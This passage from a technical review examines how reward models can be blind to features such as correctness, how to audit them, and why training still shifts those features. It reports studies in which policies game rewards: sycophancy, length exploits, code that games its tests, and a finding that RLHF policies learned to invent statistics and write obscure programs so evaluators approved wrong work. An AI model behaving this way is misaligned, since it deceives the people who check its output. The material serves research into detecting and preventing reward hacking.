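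Redundancy can't explain the result for the last feed-forward sublayer, because no later sublayer can compensate for it. The library's patching method may be responsible. It aligns the two responses from the start and copies only as many positions as the shorter one has. If the rejected response is shorter, the last position of the preferred one is unchanged. The head reads only that position, so patching the last sublayer then has no effect. The 30-point effect at the other end of the network is nearly five times the average gap between the two responses in a helpfulness pair, so patching that early probably produces hidden states that no real text would.

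The correlations also come from only three pairs per model, one each for helpfulness, correctness and safety. They are a good reason not to infer causes from attribution, but they don't measure how much the two methods disagree in general.

### Removing a direction instead of adding one

Adding a vector to the hidden state shows how the score would change if the state moved, while removing a direction from the hidden states of real responses tests whether their scores depend on it. Fein and colleagues ran the removal test on five reward models by subtracting the component along the feature's direction from each final hidden state.

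Before the hedging direction was removed, all five reward models scored a blunt wrong answer above the same answer with a hedge. Their accuracy also fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer contained the hedge. Removing the direction reduced this bias in every model, so the models encode hedging and use it to lower the reward, even when the answer is wrong and a hedge should raise it.

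Removing directions also worked against biases about length and answer position, but not against sycophancy, the tendency to reward agreement with the user, or sensitivity to the writing styles of particular language models. The scores clearly respond to both sycophancy and model style, but not through a single direction that is the same in every context. A near-zero cosine between w and a single vector averaged from many sycophantic responses would therefore be weak evidence that the reward model is blind to sycophancy.

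### What a successful probe is reading

A probe can succeed by reading something that is only correlated with the feature. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) used probes to predict, before a language model had written any code, whether the code would pass its tests. The probe ranked a passing task above a failing one 88.1% of the time, but ranking by prompt length alone was right 65.7% of the time, so the probe should be compared with that figure rather than with the 50% expected from guessing. The study also subtracted from each entry of the hidden state the part that prompt length predicts linearly, so that the probe couldn't just read the length.

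A harder problem arises when two features coincide in every training example. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) examines probes trained on a language model answering truthfully and then used to detect deception. In the training data, the true answer is always the answer the task calls for, so a probe for one is also a probe for the other. Reward model data can have the same problem with correctness and rater approval. If raters chose the correct response in every pair, the "correctness" direction is also an approval direction, and it will tend to have a high cosine with w whether or not the model tracks correctness. Pairs in which raters chose the wrong answer would separate the two.

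*Probing Preference Representations* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applied probes to many reward models. Its benchmark, MRMBench, trains a linear classifier on the final hidden state for each of six qualities: harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. In the easier version, which has two labels per quality, the reward model FsfairX averaged 76.4%, while Llama 3 8B Instruct, an ordinary chat model from the same family, averaged 71.8%.

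Reward models start from language models and inherit their representations, as Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*. Most of what these probes find was therefore probably there before preference training. A probe that decodes correctness from a reward model may be reading knowledge that preference training never connected to the score.

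Some of the MRMBench accuracies may not come from decoding. For complexity, five reward models have the same accuracy, 90.9%. That would happen if about 91% of the test responses had one label and each probe always chose it. The probes also train for a single pass over the data, about 100 updates, so a low accuracy could mean that a probe hadn't finished learning.

Huo and colleagues also trained policies against ten reward models of their own. For every quality, the correlation between probe accuracy and the policy's win rate was above 0.8. But the ten models differed mainly in how much preference data they were trained on, from 50,000 to 400,000 pairs. More data could improve both the hidden states and the head, so the correlation doesn't show that the head uses the features a probe can decode.

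Huo and colleagues also propose a way to tell which qualities a score relies on, by measuring how close the response's hidden state is to typical examples of each quality. This distance doesn't involve w, so it would be the same even if the head ignored the quality. It is more useful for flagging unusual responses. When they dropped responses that were far from all the examples during PPO training, the policy's win rate was 62.5%, compared with 57.3% for ordinary PPO and 54.3% when they dropped the same number at random.

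### When the probe is the problem

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) shows that whether a classifier can detect information in a reward model's hidden states can depend on how those states are represented. GPT-4o reworded the responses in a pair, keeping their meaning, until the reward model reversed its preference. A classifier then had to tell the reworded pairs from the originals. On Anthropic's harmlessness data, its accuracy across four reward models was 51% to 56% with raw hidden states and 92% to 95% with sparse autoencoder features from the same states.

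A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites each hidden state as a long list of features, most of them zero for any given word, with each meant to represent one recognizable thing. Both methods average over the words of a response, but part of the autoencoder's advantage here may come from setting negative values to zero first. If a feature is +1 on one word and −1 on another, the raw average is 0, while the autoencoder's average is 0.5. The raw-state classifier may therefore have failed because averaging removed the information. Whether or not this explanation is right, the first classifier's 51% result alone would have been weak evidence that the information was missing.

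The method detects false sensitivity, because the preference flips while the meaning stays the same. It may also be detecting GPT-4o's wording. Rewordings that left the preference unchanged would be a good control.

Sparse autoencoders could also help find blind directions. Each feature has a fixed vector d, and w·d gives its weight in the reward without scoring any text. Nadaf proposes computing these weights for a whole list of features but has not done so. Features with weights near zero would be candidates for blind directions, but people would still have to work out what they represent and whether anyone cares about them.

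### An adversary and an auditor

*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses a policy to find exploits, whereas in the methods so far a researcher mostly chooses what to look for. One language model, the Hacker, is trained with PPO to get high scores from a fixed reward model. A second network, the Auditor, takes the reward model's hidden state just before the head as input and estimates the probability that a response is genuine. The Hacker gets extra reward for responses that the Auditor accepts, so each has to adapt to the other.

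The Auditor's genuine examples are preferred responses from the preference data, which Beigi and colleagues check against a separate measure for each task. For the exploits, they need Hacker responses whose high scores are undeserved, and they pick these with a suspicion score:

S = (1 − C) · G.

G is the amount by which the Hacker's reward exceeds the preferred response's, divided by the reward gap between the preferred and rejected responses. If there is no excess, G is zero. C is the cosine between two vectors in hidden space, one from the rejected response to the preferred response and the other from the rejected response to the Hacker's. Suppose the rejected response scores 1, the preferred response 2 and the Hacker's 4, so G is 2. If the Hacker's response lies in nearly the same direction as the preferred one, with C = 0.9, S is only 0.2. If C = 0.2, S is 1.6, and the response is a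 likely exploit.

The reward is a single weighted sum of thousands of hidden-state entries, so genuine and exploitative responses can receive similar rewards even when their hidden states are distinguishable. Beigi and colleagues took 500 responses of each kind, all with rewards above 0.85, and chose them so that the average rewards were almost equal (0.91 for genuine responses and 0.89 for exploits). The Auditor gave the genuine responses an average probability of being genuine of 0.89, and the exploits 0.21. GPT-4, reading only the text, gave 0.78 and 0.34. The hidden state therefore contains information about exploitation that the reward head doesn't use to lower the reward.

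This separation could be partly circular, because C helps choose the exploits. Beigi and colleagues tested for this by training an Auditor without C. It ranked a genuine response above an exploit 78% of the time, compared with 82% for the full method. They then built a test set in which the exploits had high values of C and the genuine responses had low ones, and the full method still did so 79% of the time.

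Authorship is another confound. The genuine examples come from a dataset and the exploits from the Hacker, so the Auditor may partly be detecting the source of the text. When Beigi and colleagues treated every Hacker response as an exploit, without filtering, the Auditor still reached 74%. Genuine high-scoring responses from the Hacker would make a better comparison, but they may be rare. Among the high-scoring code responses Beigi and colleagues plotted, 303 were exploits and 2 were genuine.

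Results from policy training make it less likely that authorship is the whole explanation. Beigi and colleagues multiplied each reward by a power of the Auditor's probability and trained new policies on the result. With Llama 3.1 8B, 36.4% of answers were sycophantic, compared with 67.6% under ordinary PPO, and helpfulness hardly changed (78.6 and 79.2). An Auditor that marked down all machine-written text equally would not have had this effect.

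Exploitation spread during training as a growing share of the policy's responses moved into a region of high reward and low alignment with the preferred direction. That share reached 26% for sycophancy, 40% for length and 42% for code that games its tests. Most responses stayed outside this region, so an overall average would have understated the change. The percentages depend on where the Auditor sets the region's boundary.

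An Auditor trained on either sycophancy or length detected the other fairly well, ranking genuine responses above exploits 75% to 77% of the time. Transfer to or from code gaming was weak, at 55% to 62%. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) cites a similar pattern in language models after reinforcement learning, where task-specific probes still separated hacked code from honest code, but general deception probes did much worse.

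Because of how G is defined, the method detects only undeserved gains in reward, so it can miss a policy that loses accuracy along a blind direction without such gains. If a response gets a date wrong but scores exactly as high as the preferred response, G and S are both zero, and the Auditor doesn't flag the response as an exploit. The Hacker also has no incentive to produce such errors, because they don't raise its reward.

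### Rewriting the text, without access to the weights

Probes and auditors need the reward model's hidden states, which outsiders don't have when a company keeps its model private. Counterfactual rewriting needs only the reward model's scores. One example is RATE, the double-rewriting method of Reber and colleagues.

A test for blindness has to return zero when the true effect is zero. Reber and colleagues checked this by using a sentiment classifier as the reward model, because a movie review's length should hardly affect its sentiment score. They then selected reviews to make length increasingly correlated with positive sentiment. As the correlation grew, directly comparing long and short reviews gave a growing estimate of length's effect. The estimate from a single rewrite drifted below zero, while the RATE estimate stayed near zero throughout.

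RATE also estimates separately the effects of removing a feature from responses that have it and adding it to responses that lack it, which can differ substantially. A scorer might penalize removing a caveat from a medical answer but give no reward for adding one elsewhere, and a policy that starts out writing caveats would then face only the penalty. The method is fairly cheap, and rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost roughly $60 in the paper's experiments.

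If rewriting shows that a feature has no effect on the score, the feature could be absent from the hidden state or encoded there but not used. Rewriting works well as a first step, with probes reserved for the features that don't affect the score. It also requires a feature that a language model can add and remove on request, and someone has to judge whether the rewrites did so.

### Features nobody thought to name

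The main objection to tests built on contrast pairs is that they find only what somebody thought to test. For example, the distortion index in Nadaf's library gives its highest value to a quality that no test covers, but only if that quality is on the user's list. An audit of length, tone and hedging could find no problems even if the reward model ignored units of measurement.

Automated search relies less on human guesses. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, show a language model some responses with their rewards and ask what the high-scoring ones have in common. Another model then makes minimal edits to responses to add or remove each proposed attribute. An attribute counts as a bias if the reward model prefers the version with it but the judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, prefers the version without it. A language model then generates variations of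 the most promising candidates, and the cycle repeats.

This process found that a leading 8-billion-parameter Skywork model often prefers text with triple spaces between words, which few auditors would have thought to check. The search began with spelling errors, which the model penalized, then tried repeated words and finally extra spaces. The process also led Wang and colleagues to test details about events that never happened, which raised the reward by an average of 2.52 points. Of 17 candidates in the final test on new prompts, 10 held up for both the reward model and the judge.

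In *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) use the reward model as its own adversary to find its failures, also without a list of attributes. *RewardExplainer* (2026) starts from 50 preference pairs per model and looks for explanations where the reward model's preferences differ from people's. It keeps an explanation only if edits in both directions change the model's behavior as predicted.

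These searches find mostly false sensitivity because they select for attributes that move the score. A feature that the score ignores fails the test in *RewardExplainer* and produces no trend for Wang and colleagues' first language model to detect. A search for blindness would instead need to keep the edits that barely change the reward but make a judge strongly prefer one version. It could start from responses with nearly equal rewards and ask the judge which is better and why.

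Such a search would depend heavily on the judge, which may miss the same errors as the reward model. For code and mathematics, a program can often check the answer instead. An empty result would also be hard to interpret. *UNMASK* (2026), which searches text datasets for surface patterns that predict the labels, rediscovered length and formatting patterns in RewardBench 2 without being told to look for them. In the benchmark's section on precise instructions, where many reward models do badly, none of its 95 candidate patterns was significant. There could be no surface pattern in that section, or there could be one that the method's vocabulary of lengths, counts and phrases can't express.

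## Why optimization moves features that earn no reward

If a reward model ignores correctness, its scores don't push a policy to become more or less correct. Training may still change correctness, for three main reasons. Correctness may be correlated with something that raises the reward, it may compete with rewarded features for a limited resource, or it may drift because nothing in the reward holds it in place. Each explanation depends on different assumptions. A blind direction does harm only if the ignored feature gets worse, and only competition predicts that the change will usually be for the worse.

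The calculations below use the earlier example, in which the reward is polish (r = p) and the true value is V = 2c + p, where c is correctness.

### Correlation with a rewarded feature

Optimization raises the probability of whole responses, so whatever tends to accompany polish becomes more common along with it. For the exact optimum of the KL-penalized objective, a short calculation gives the size of this effect. Let m be anything measurable about a response, such as whether its date is right, and let W = exp(r/β)/Z. The optimal policy multiplies each response's probability under the reference policy by W, so the average of m after training equals the reference policy's average of m·W. Since W itself averages 1 under the reference policy,

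change in m = E[m·W] − E[m]·E[W] = Cov(m, W),

with all averages over the reference policy's responses to one prompt. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* for any distribution of rewards. The reward does not have to depend on m at all. A feature with zero weight in the reward keeps its average only if it is uncorrelated with W.

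The formula applies to each prompt separately, so it doesn't include correlations across prompts. For example, hard questions may get answers that are both clumsier and less accurate, but we can't infer from this whether the more polished of two answers to the same question is more accurate.

Suppose c and p are jointly normal among the reference policy's responses to a prompt, each with variance 1, and have correlation ρ. Multiplying the density of p by exp(p/β) gives a normal distribution with the same variance and a mean higher by 1/β. c equals ρp plus noise independent of p, and the reweighting doesn't affect the noise. Mean correctness therefore changes by ρ/β, and mean true value by (1 + 2ρ)/β. At β = 0.5, the changes are as follows.

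| Correlation ρ | Polish | Correctness | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | +2 | +0.6 | +3.2 |
| −0.5 | +2 | −1.0 | 0 |
| −0.8 | +2 | −1.6 | −1.2 |

The reward rises by the same amount in every row, and the KL divergence is always 1/(2β²) = 2, so a developer who watches only these two numbers can't tell the rows apart. The break-even correlation of −0.5 depends on how much people care about correctness, the feature the reward ignores. If correctness counted ten times as much as polish, any correlation below −0.1 would lower true value.

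With normal distributions, a lower β moves correctness further in the same direction, so there is no point at which an improvement turns into a decline. Real rewards needn't be normal, and the exponential gives the highest-scoring responses most of the weight when β is small. Suppose a reference policy produces three kinds of response to a prompt:

- 49.5% are plain and wrong, with reward 0.
- 49.5% are polished and right, with reward 1.
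- 1% are extravagantly polished and wrong, with reward 3.

The correlation between reward and correctness is 0.85, but strong optimization still makes the policy less accurate. At β = 1 the optimal policy is right 66% of the time, up from 49.5%. Its accuracy falls to 45% at β = 0.5 and 1.6% at β = 0.25, because the rare third kind of response comes to dominate. The reward model is blind to correctness in all these cases, and only the strength of optimization differs. Yu and colleagues attributed the decline of best-of-N selection to a similar cause.

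Monteiro Paes and colleagues point out that the covariance involves only the reference policy, so developers can estimate the effect of training before they start. They sample responses, score them, measure the feature of interest and compute the covariance. This could provide a warning with little effort when the ignored feature is one that a program or an expert can check. But in the example above, a sample of 20 responses has an 82% chance of containing none of the third kind. At β = 0.25, developers using such a sample would estimate that the policy will be right about 98% of the time.

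Polish and correctness are plausibly usually positively correlated, because people who write well tend to know their subject and language models learned from what people wrote. Training for polish should then improve correctness a little, even if the reward model is blind to correctness. This argument is weaker for particular features. For example, an answer with appropriate caveats may read less smoothly than a confident one, in which case a policy trained for smoothness would lose caveats. At low β, the correlation among the highest-scoring responses also matters, and ordinary samples provide little evidence about it.

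Training may also never reach the policy that the formula describes. In experiments on safety and summarization, Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that best-of-N came close to the theoretical limit on reward for a given KL divergence, while policies trained with PPO, GRPO (a PPO variant that compares responses to the same prompt) and DPO fell well short of it. A trained policy that gets less reward at the same KL divergence has changed in ways that the reward doesn't account for, and those could include changes in features that the reward model ignores.

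### Competition for limited effort

When two features draw on the same resource, a policy can gain reward by giving up the one that earns none. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) formalizes this. In its model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, but a robot maximizes a proxy that depends on only some of them. Raising any attribute uses up part of a shared resource, and no attribute can fall below its minimum.

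Their first theorem is that if the optimization settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends up at its minimum. The proof is by contradiction. If an omitted attribute ended above its minimum, lowering it slightly would free some of the resource, which the robot could use to increase an attribute in the proxy. The new state would be feasible and have a higher proxy score, so the final state wouldn't have been optimal.

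Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends online content. Its designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the true utility is the sum of the four. Users' limited attention keeps the sum of the four squared values at or below 100. Utility is highest, at 20, when each value equals 5. If the system instead optimizes the sum of ad revenue and engagement quality, those two rise to about 7.07 each while diversity and well-being fall to zero, which gives a utility of about 14.1. Whether optimization lowers utility depends on the starting point, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume one with high diversity and well-being.

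A second theorem gives conditions under which the person can end up arbitrarily badly off. Roughly, it must be impossible to keep utility above a given level while some attribute goes to infinity, and an omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. The result matters less for a language model, because an answer can't be less correct than having every claim false. The potential loss is therefore limited, even if it is large.

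The theorem on omitted attributes doesn't say how quickly they fall or what happens if the robot also has some concern for them. Wang and Huang (2026) address the latter in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, which adapts a classic economic model of employees with several tasks, only some of which their employer can measure. A policy divides a fixed amount of effort among several qualities, each with diminishing returns. For instance, let

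c = √e₁, p = √e₂, e₁ + e₂ = 1,

where e₁ is the effort spent on correctness and e₂ the effort spent on polish. The best division for V = 2c + p is e₁ = 0.8 and e₂ = 0.2, which gives V = √5, or about 2.24. If only polish earns reward, all the effort goes there. Then c = 0, p = 1 and V = 1, less than half the best value.

Wang and Huang allow cases in between, using a number λ from 0 to 1 to measure how far the policy's behavior follows the evaluation instead of the true objective. A quality with true weight w and reward weight r gets the effective weight λr + (1 − λ)w, and a quality that the evaluation doesn't cover gets (1 − λ)w. The quality's distortion index D is its effective weight divided by w. If polish has a reward weight of 1, its index is always 1, and the other results are as follows.

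| λ | D for correctness | Correctness | Polish | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.89 | 0.45 | 2.24 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 2.12 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.98 | 1.37 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Wang and Huang prove that a quality outside the evaluation never gets more effort than it would in the best division, and typically gets strictly less. They present this as evidence that reward hacking is unavoidable, but the loss can be small. At λ = 0.5, the policy halves the weight of correctness relative to polish and loses only 5% of the true value. The proof also compares the policy with the best possible one, not with the policy before training, so a quality can get less than its best share without getting worse. If training doubles the available effort while λ = 0.5, correctness still gets less than its best share, but it reaches 1.0, which is higher than the 0.89 in the original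 best division.

To predict hacking, a quality's distortion index has to be compared with the indices of the other qualities, because total effort is fixed. Wang and Huang compare it with 1 instead. According to them, when returns to effort are the same for every quality, a measured quality gets too much effort if its index is above 1 and too little if it is below 1. Suppose the reward weight of polish is 0.8 and λ = 0.5. Its index is then 0.9, so by their rule polish should get too little effort. But the effective weights are 1 for correctness and 0.9 for polish, and polish gets 45% of the effort, more than twice its best share of 20%. Polish gains because the weight of correctness falls by half, which frees effort for other qualities.

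Wang and Huang also base their claim of inevitability on counting. They assume that an evaluation reports fewer numbers than there are qualities, and argue that a single overall score controls only one direction in the space of qualities. That is true, but one direction can be enough. A policy that maximizes the single score 2c + p, for example, divides its effort perfectly. Optimization does harm only if the score has the wrong weights, and the number of outputs doesn't determine the weights. Wang and Huang also predict that hacking will worsen as policies use more tools, because each pair of tools can add its own quality to check, and 10 tools make 45 pairs while 50 make 1,225. But one test of the final result, such as whether a program runs, can depend on many pairs at once.

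Real reward models rarely have weights of exactly zero. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar objection from Neth, that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider only proxies that omit an attribute entirely and should also consider simplified proxies that respond to every attribute. In the effort example, a small weight on correctness makes little difference. If the reward is p + 0.05c, the policy reaches a correctness of 0.05 and a true value of 1.10, compared with 0 and 1 when the weight is zero.

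The assumption that effort is scarce is more doubtful for language models. Some features do compete for limited resources. A friendly opening paragraph may displace a caveat in an answer capped at 200 words, and a small network may not be able to learn every skill equally well. But many features don't compete this way. "Cyril Ramaphosa" takes about as many words as "Jacob Zuma", so a policy that can already produce the right name frees no resources for polish by giving the wrong one. The theorem's proof therefore fails in such cases. Limiting KL divergence doesn't create competition either, because leaving correctness unchanged adds no KL divergence.

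The other doubtful assumption is that effort on one quality doesn't improve the others. Wang and Huang acknowledge that working through a problem can make an answer both more accurate and more coherent, so accuracy can improve even when only coherence earns reward. In the example, suppose each unit of polish also adds half a unit of correctness, so c = √e₁ + 0.5√e₂. A policy that earns reward only for polish now reaches V = 2, and the best possible value is 2.83, so the loss shrinks from 55% to 29%.

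Competition therefore seems more likely to remove things that take space or work, such as caveats, checks of edge cases and complete lists of legal elements, than to make a policy give wrong facts where it could give correct ones. It can also produce the negative correlations in the previous explanation, since among answers of equal length, the most polished may have gained their polish at the expense of content. If some answers are more careful overall, the correlation between polish and content will be positive instead. Wang and Huang report no experiments, and measuring this correlation among a policy's own responses would be a simple first test.

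### Drift among equally rewarded responses

Even with no correlation and no competition, training can change the relative odds of responses that earn the same reward. At the exact KL-penalized optimum, two such responses keep the relative odds they had before training. But training algorithms approach an optimum in small steps, which don't always preserve those odds.

In a simple example, a policy gives responses A, B and C with probabilities 50%, 30% and 20%. A and B earn a reward of 1 and differ only in a date, while C earns 0. Each response has an adjustable number, its logit, and a softmax converts the logits into these probabilities. The ordinary policy gradient, without a KL penalty, changes each logit in proportion to the response's probability times the difference between its reward and the average reward. The average is 0.8, so the logit of A rises by 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 times the step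 size, and that of B by only 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 times the step size. A's logit rises more because A was already more common. When small steps have reduced C to 1%, A has a probability of 78% and B of 21%. With unlimited training, A's probability approaches 100%.

If B has the right date, accuracy on the date falls from 30% to 21%. If A has it, accuracy rises from 50% to 78%. The reward is the same in both cases, and only the starting policy determines whether accuracy rises or falls. In practice, training samples a limited number of responses, so chance also affects the result. If the two probabilities were close, sampling B a few extra times by chance early in training could reverse the outcome.

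Ties also make a policy sensitive to tiny differences in reward. Xu (2025) proves in *The Policy Cliff* that if several responses share the highest reward, an arbitrarily small change to the reward can make an optimal policy switch from one to another. If an optimal policy chooses evenly among ten tied responses, a tiny bonus for one of them raises its probability from 10% to 100%. These results apply to policies that maximize reward without a penalty. A KL penalty makes the switch gradual, but a small difference in reward can still have a large effect. In the earlier example of an untested direction, the leftover weight was 0.02. At β = 0.01, that weight would multiply the odds between two otherwise tied responses by 7.4 if they differed by one unit along that direction.

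Xu uses ties in reward to explain why models ignore instructions about format or length. If the reward depends only on whether the answer is right, a right answer earns the same whether or not it follows the instructions, so a policy that ignores them is optimal for the training reward but not for the true one. Xu calls this taking the path of least resistance, but a tie alone doesn't explain why a policy would ignore instructions, since following them would be just as optimal. The explanation works only if the starting policy often ignores them or if following them makes a right answer less likely.

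A language model uses the same parameters for every response instead of a separate logit for each, so an update that makes one response more polished can also change the facts, tone and length of others. If this happens on a large scale, policies trained on different rewards should change in similar ways. Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba (2026) found such a pattern in *PoEM*. They used GRPO to train 20 copies of a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, each on a simple programmed reward such as readability, formality or variety of vocabulary. For each of 2,400 responses, they then measured the log ratio of its probability under each trained policy to its probability under the original model. At the exact optimum, this log ratio would equal the reward divided by β, plus a constant for each prompt, so the policies would vary along as many directions as their rewards. They varied along about half as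 many, even though the changes to their weights were nearly at right angles.

A test with ten learned reward models gave a similar result. Hamidieh and colleagues tried to predict each policy's changes from the other nine policies' changes, and each reward from the other nine rewards. In the median case, the other policies accounted for 88% of the variation in a policy's changes, while the other rewards accounted for only 50% in its reward.

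What a policy learns therefore depends partly on something other than its reward. Hamidieh and colleagues suggest that training may move a model along certain directions whatever the reward, that the starting model may offer only a few behaviors that are easy to strengthen, or that the same behaviors may increase different rewards. In the first two cases, a feature could change in much the same way under many reward models that ignore it, so replacing one of these models with another might have little effect on the feature.

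The size of the gap depends on how Hamidieh and colleagues measured it. With the ten learned reward models and responses from the trained policies, the effective number of directions was 6.09 for policies and 8.00 for rewards, a narrower gap than with the original model's responses. With a set of four reward models, the gap appeared only on the original model's responses. Response length might also explain part of the gap, because a response's log-ratio is a sum over its tokens, so longer responses can have larger values under every policy. The model was small, and Hamidieh and colleagues did not test whether their method predicts unintended effects. Their results make shared drift more plausible but don't show that it harms features people care about.

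Drift in features such as formality seems no more likely to harm than to help, because the reward doesn't select its direction. Drift is more likely to harm correctness if the policy already gets most answers right. There is usually one right date and many wrong ones, so when such a policy is asked for dates, a change unrelated to accuracy is more likely to break a right answer than to repair a wrong one. Drift should therefore do the most damage to precise skills that the starting policy already has, and a policy that starts out poor should lose less.

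### An experiment in which approval rose without correctness

The closest experimental evidence comes from *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), in which Wen, Zhong and colleagues used PPO to train 7-billion-parameter policies on two tasks with known correct answers. In the reading task, a policy chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote a Python program. People then judged whether the answer or program was correct, with a limit of three minutes for an answer and ten for a program.

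For the reading task, Wen and colleagues used two reward models, one trained on general chat preferences and the other on people's judgments of similar arguments. They had too few human judgments to train one for programs, so they gave a reward of 1 to any program that passed the two simplest of a problem's tests. This imitated their evaluators, who wrote 2.4 simple tests per program on average. The table shows percentages before and after training, except for the change in approval, which is in percentage points. False approvals are wrong results that people judged correct, counted only on questions where both policies were wrong.

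| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | False approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general chat preferences | +9.4 | 40.8 → 48.2 | 46.7 → 70.2 |
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | +6.0 | 42.9 → 58.5 | 41.0 → 65.1 |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 | 31.3 → 45.7 | 29.6 → 47.9 |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. The policies had become better at persuading people, for instance by inventing statistics or making consistent arguments for wrong answers. The evaluators spent about as long on the trained policies' work as on the original policies', so carelessness doesn't explain the result. The policies were also able to learn the tasks, since correctness rose when Wen and colleagues instead rewarded only correct results.

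Wen and colleagues didn't measure how the two learned reward models responded to correctness, so the reading results don't establish that either model was blind to it. The programming reward is a clearer case because its blindness follows from its design. Problems had 34 tests on average, and a program that passed only the two simple tests earned as much as one that passed them all.

If correlation were the only mechanism, training should have improved programming. Every fully correct program passes the two simple tests, so correctness and reward can't be negatively correlated. Suppose that 40% of the original policy's programs pass the two tests and that half of those, 20% of the total, are fully correct. If training raised the pass rate to 60% by reweighting existing programs, as the exact optimum does, 30% of all programs would be fully correct. For that figure to stay at 20%, the correct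 share of the programs that pass the two tests has to fall from a half to a third. Either something other than correlation made programs worse in ways the two tests couldn't detect, or training helped only on problems that the policy could never fully solve. Wen and colleagues' averages can't rule out the second explanation.

The programs also became harder to read. Among incorrect programs, those from the trained policy had fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow. The reward depended only on running the code, so readability earned nothing. Readability is a more direct example of an unrewarded feature degrading than correctness, which stayed about the same. Drift is a plausible cause, because Wen and colleagues had first taught the policy to imitate the dataset's reference solutions, and nothing in the reward kept it close to that style. Correlation is also possible, if the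 original policy's less readable programs happened to pass simple tests more often.

Poor readability made the other errors harder to notice. Evaluators who couldn't follow a program's logic relied on their own tests, and the trained policy's incorrect programs often passed all of those tests. One such program passed 26.8% of the full set of tests. The original policy's incorrect program for the same problem passed 58.3%, but people often spotted the errors in such programs quickly. Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the trained policy's incorrect programs with a probe on its activations. The probe did little better than chance, although a similar one had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code.

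The models were small, and the evaluators had little time. People with an hour per program might have approved fewer faulty ones. But training against a real reward model has a similar limit, because the preference labels often come from people who work quickly.

### Unrewarded changes that do no harm

The run that rewarded only correct results shows that features the reward ignores don't necessarily collapse. In the reading task, the policy's arguments no longer earned reward, and people generally found them unconvincing and often answered that they were unsure. Approval rose only slightly or fell, depending on the task, but false approvals increased much less than under the original rewards. An unconvincing argument for a wrong choice is better than a persuasive one for a user who wants to know when to doubt an answer.

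An ignored feature can also improve. In the normal example with a correlation of 0.3, training for polish alone raises correctness by 0.6 standard deviations. Hamidieh and colleagues cite experiments in which rewards unrelated to the right answer still improved some models' mathematical reasoning. This may be because those models already had useful behaviors that almost any training made more common, as with response A in the three-response example. So a better score on an unrewarded feature is not evidence that the reward model can detect it, and the same reward model could have the opposite effect on a policy with different behaviors.

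## Whether a penalty for leaving the reference policy protects ignored features

Drift can occur only if training moves probability between responses that earn the same reward. The KL penalty prevents this at the exact optimum, but a real training run may stop before it gets near the optimum. The penalty protects much less against correlation and competition.

### Why equally rewarded responses keep their odds

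For a single prompt, the logarithm of the optimal policy is

log π_β(y) = log π_ref(y) + r(y)/β − log Z.

Subtracting the same expression for another response y′ removes Z:

log [π_β(y)/π_β(y′)] = log [π_ref(y)/π_ref(y′)] + [r(y) − r(y′)]/β.

If the two rewards are equal, the last term is zero, and the two responses keep their odds from the reference policy for every β above zero. Li and colleagues build on this identity and point out that it still holds when GRPO rescales the rewards within a group, because equal rewards stay equal. A similar subtraction works across prompts, so if a reward model ignores whether the user is upset, the optimal policy adjusts its odds to the user's mood as much as the reference policy did.

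Real reward models rarely give two responses exactly the same score, so the protection depends on β. A reward difference of 0.005 multiplies the odds in favor of the higher-scoring response by 1.13 at β = 0.04, but by 148 at β = 0.001.

The identity also does not cover responses with different rewards. Suppose half of a reference policy's answers to a prompt are polished and half are plain, and that 40% of the polished answers and 80% of the plain ones are correct. If the reward is 1 for polished answers and 0 for plain ones, the optimal policy at β = 0.5 gives polished answers 88% of the time. Accuracy within each group is unchanged, as the identity requires, but overall accuracy falls from 60% to 45%.

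The penalty therefore preserves correctness among equally polished answers, but average correctness across all answers still follows the covariance formula. Competition for effort can affect average correctness only through that covariance, because the optimal policy only reweights responses the reference policy could already produce.

### Transformers with a known ignored variable

Li and colleagues tested whether training reaches this optimum, using artificial data in which they knew exactly what the reward ignored. They generated the data with a hidden Markov model, a random process whose hidden states emit visible symbols. The hidden state had two parts, a task variable and a nuisance variable. They first trained four-layer transformers until the models predicted the next token almost as well as is mathematically possible.

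At certain points the transformer then had to choose a token. Each class contained two tokens, and choosing either token from the class that matched the task variable earned a reward of 1. The pretrained transformer chose between the two tokens in a class based on its estimate of the nuisance variable. This dependence did not affect the reward, so the question was whether it would persist through further training.

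Li and colleagues measured how well a probe could still decode the nuisance variable and how much that variable still affected the choice. They tested the effect on the choice by swapping in a history with the same task symbols but different nuisance symbols. The table gives both measurements as percentages of the pretrained model's values, for the part of the nuisance information that helps predict the next token.

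| Further training | Still decodable | Effect on the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, β = 0.04 | 98–100 | 78–92 |
| Reinforcement learning, β = 0 | 97 | 53–67 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 96–98 | 15–22 |

The log-odds between the two tokens provide a more direct test of the identity. Under the identity, they should follow the pretrained model's log-odds with a slope of 1, and at β = 0.04 and above the slope was between 0.93 and 1.02. Without a penalty, each class collapsed onto one token regardless of the history. For GRPO, the behavior changed somewhere between β = 0.003 and β = 0.02.

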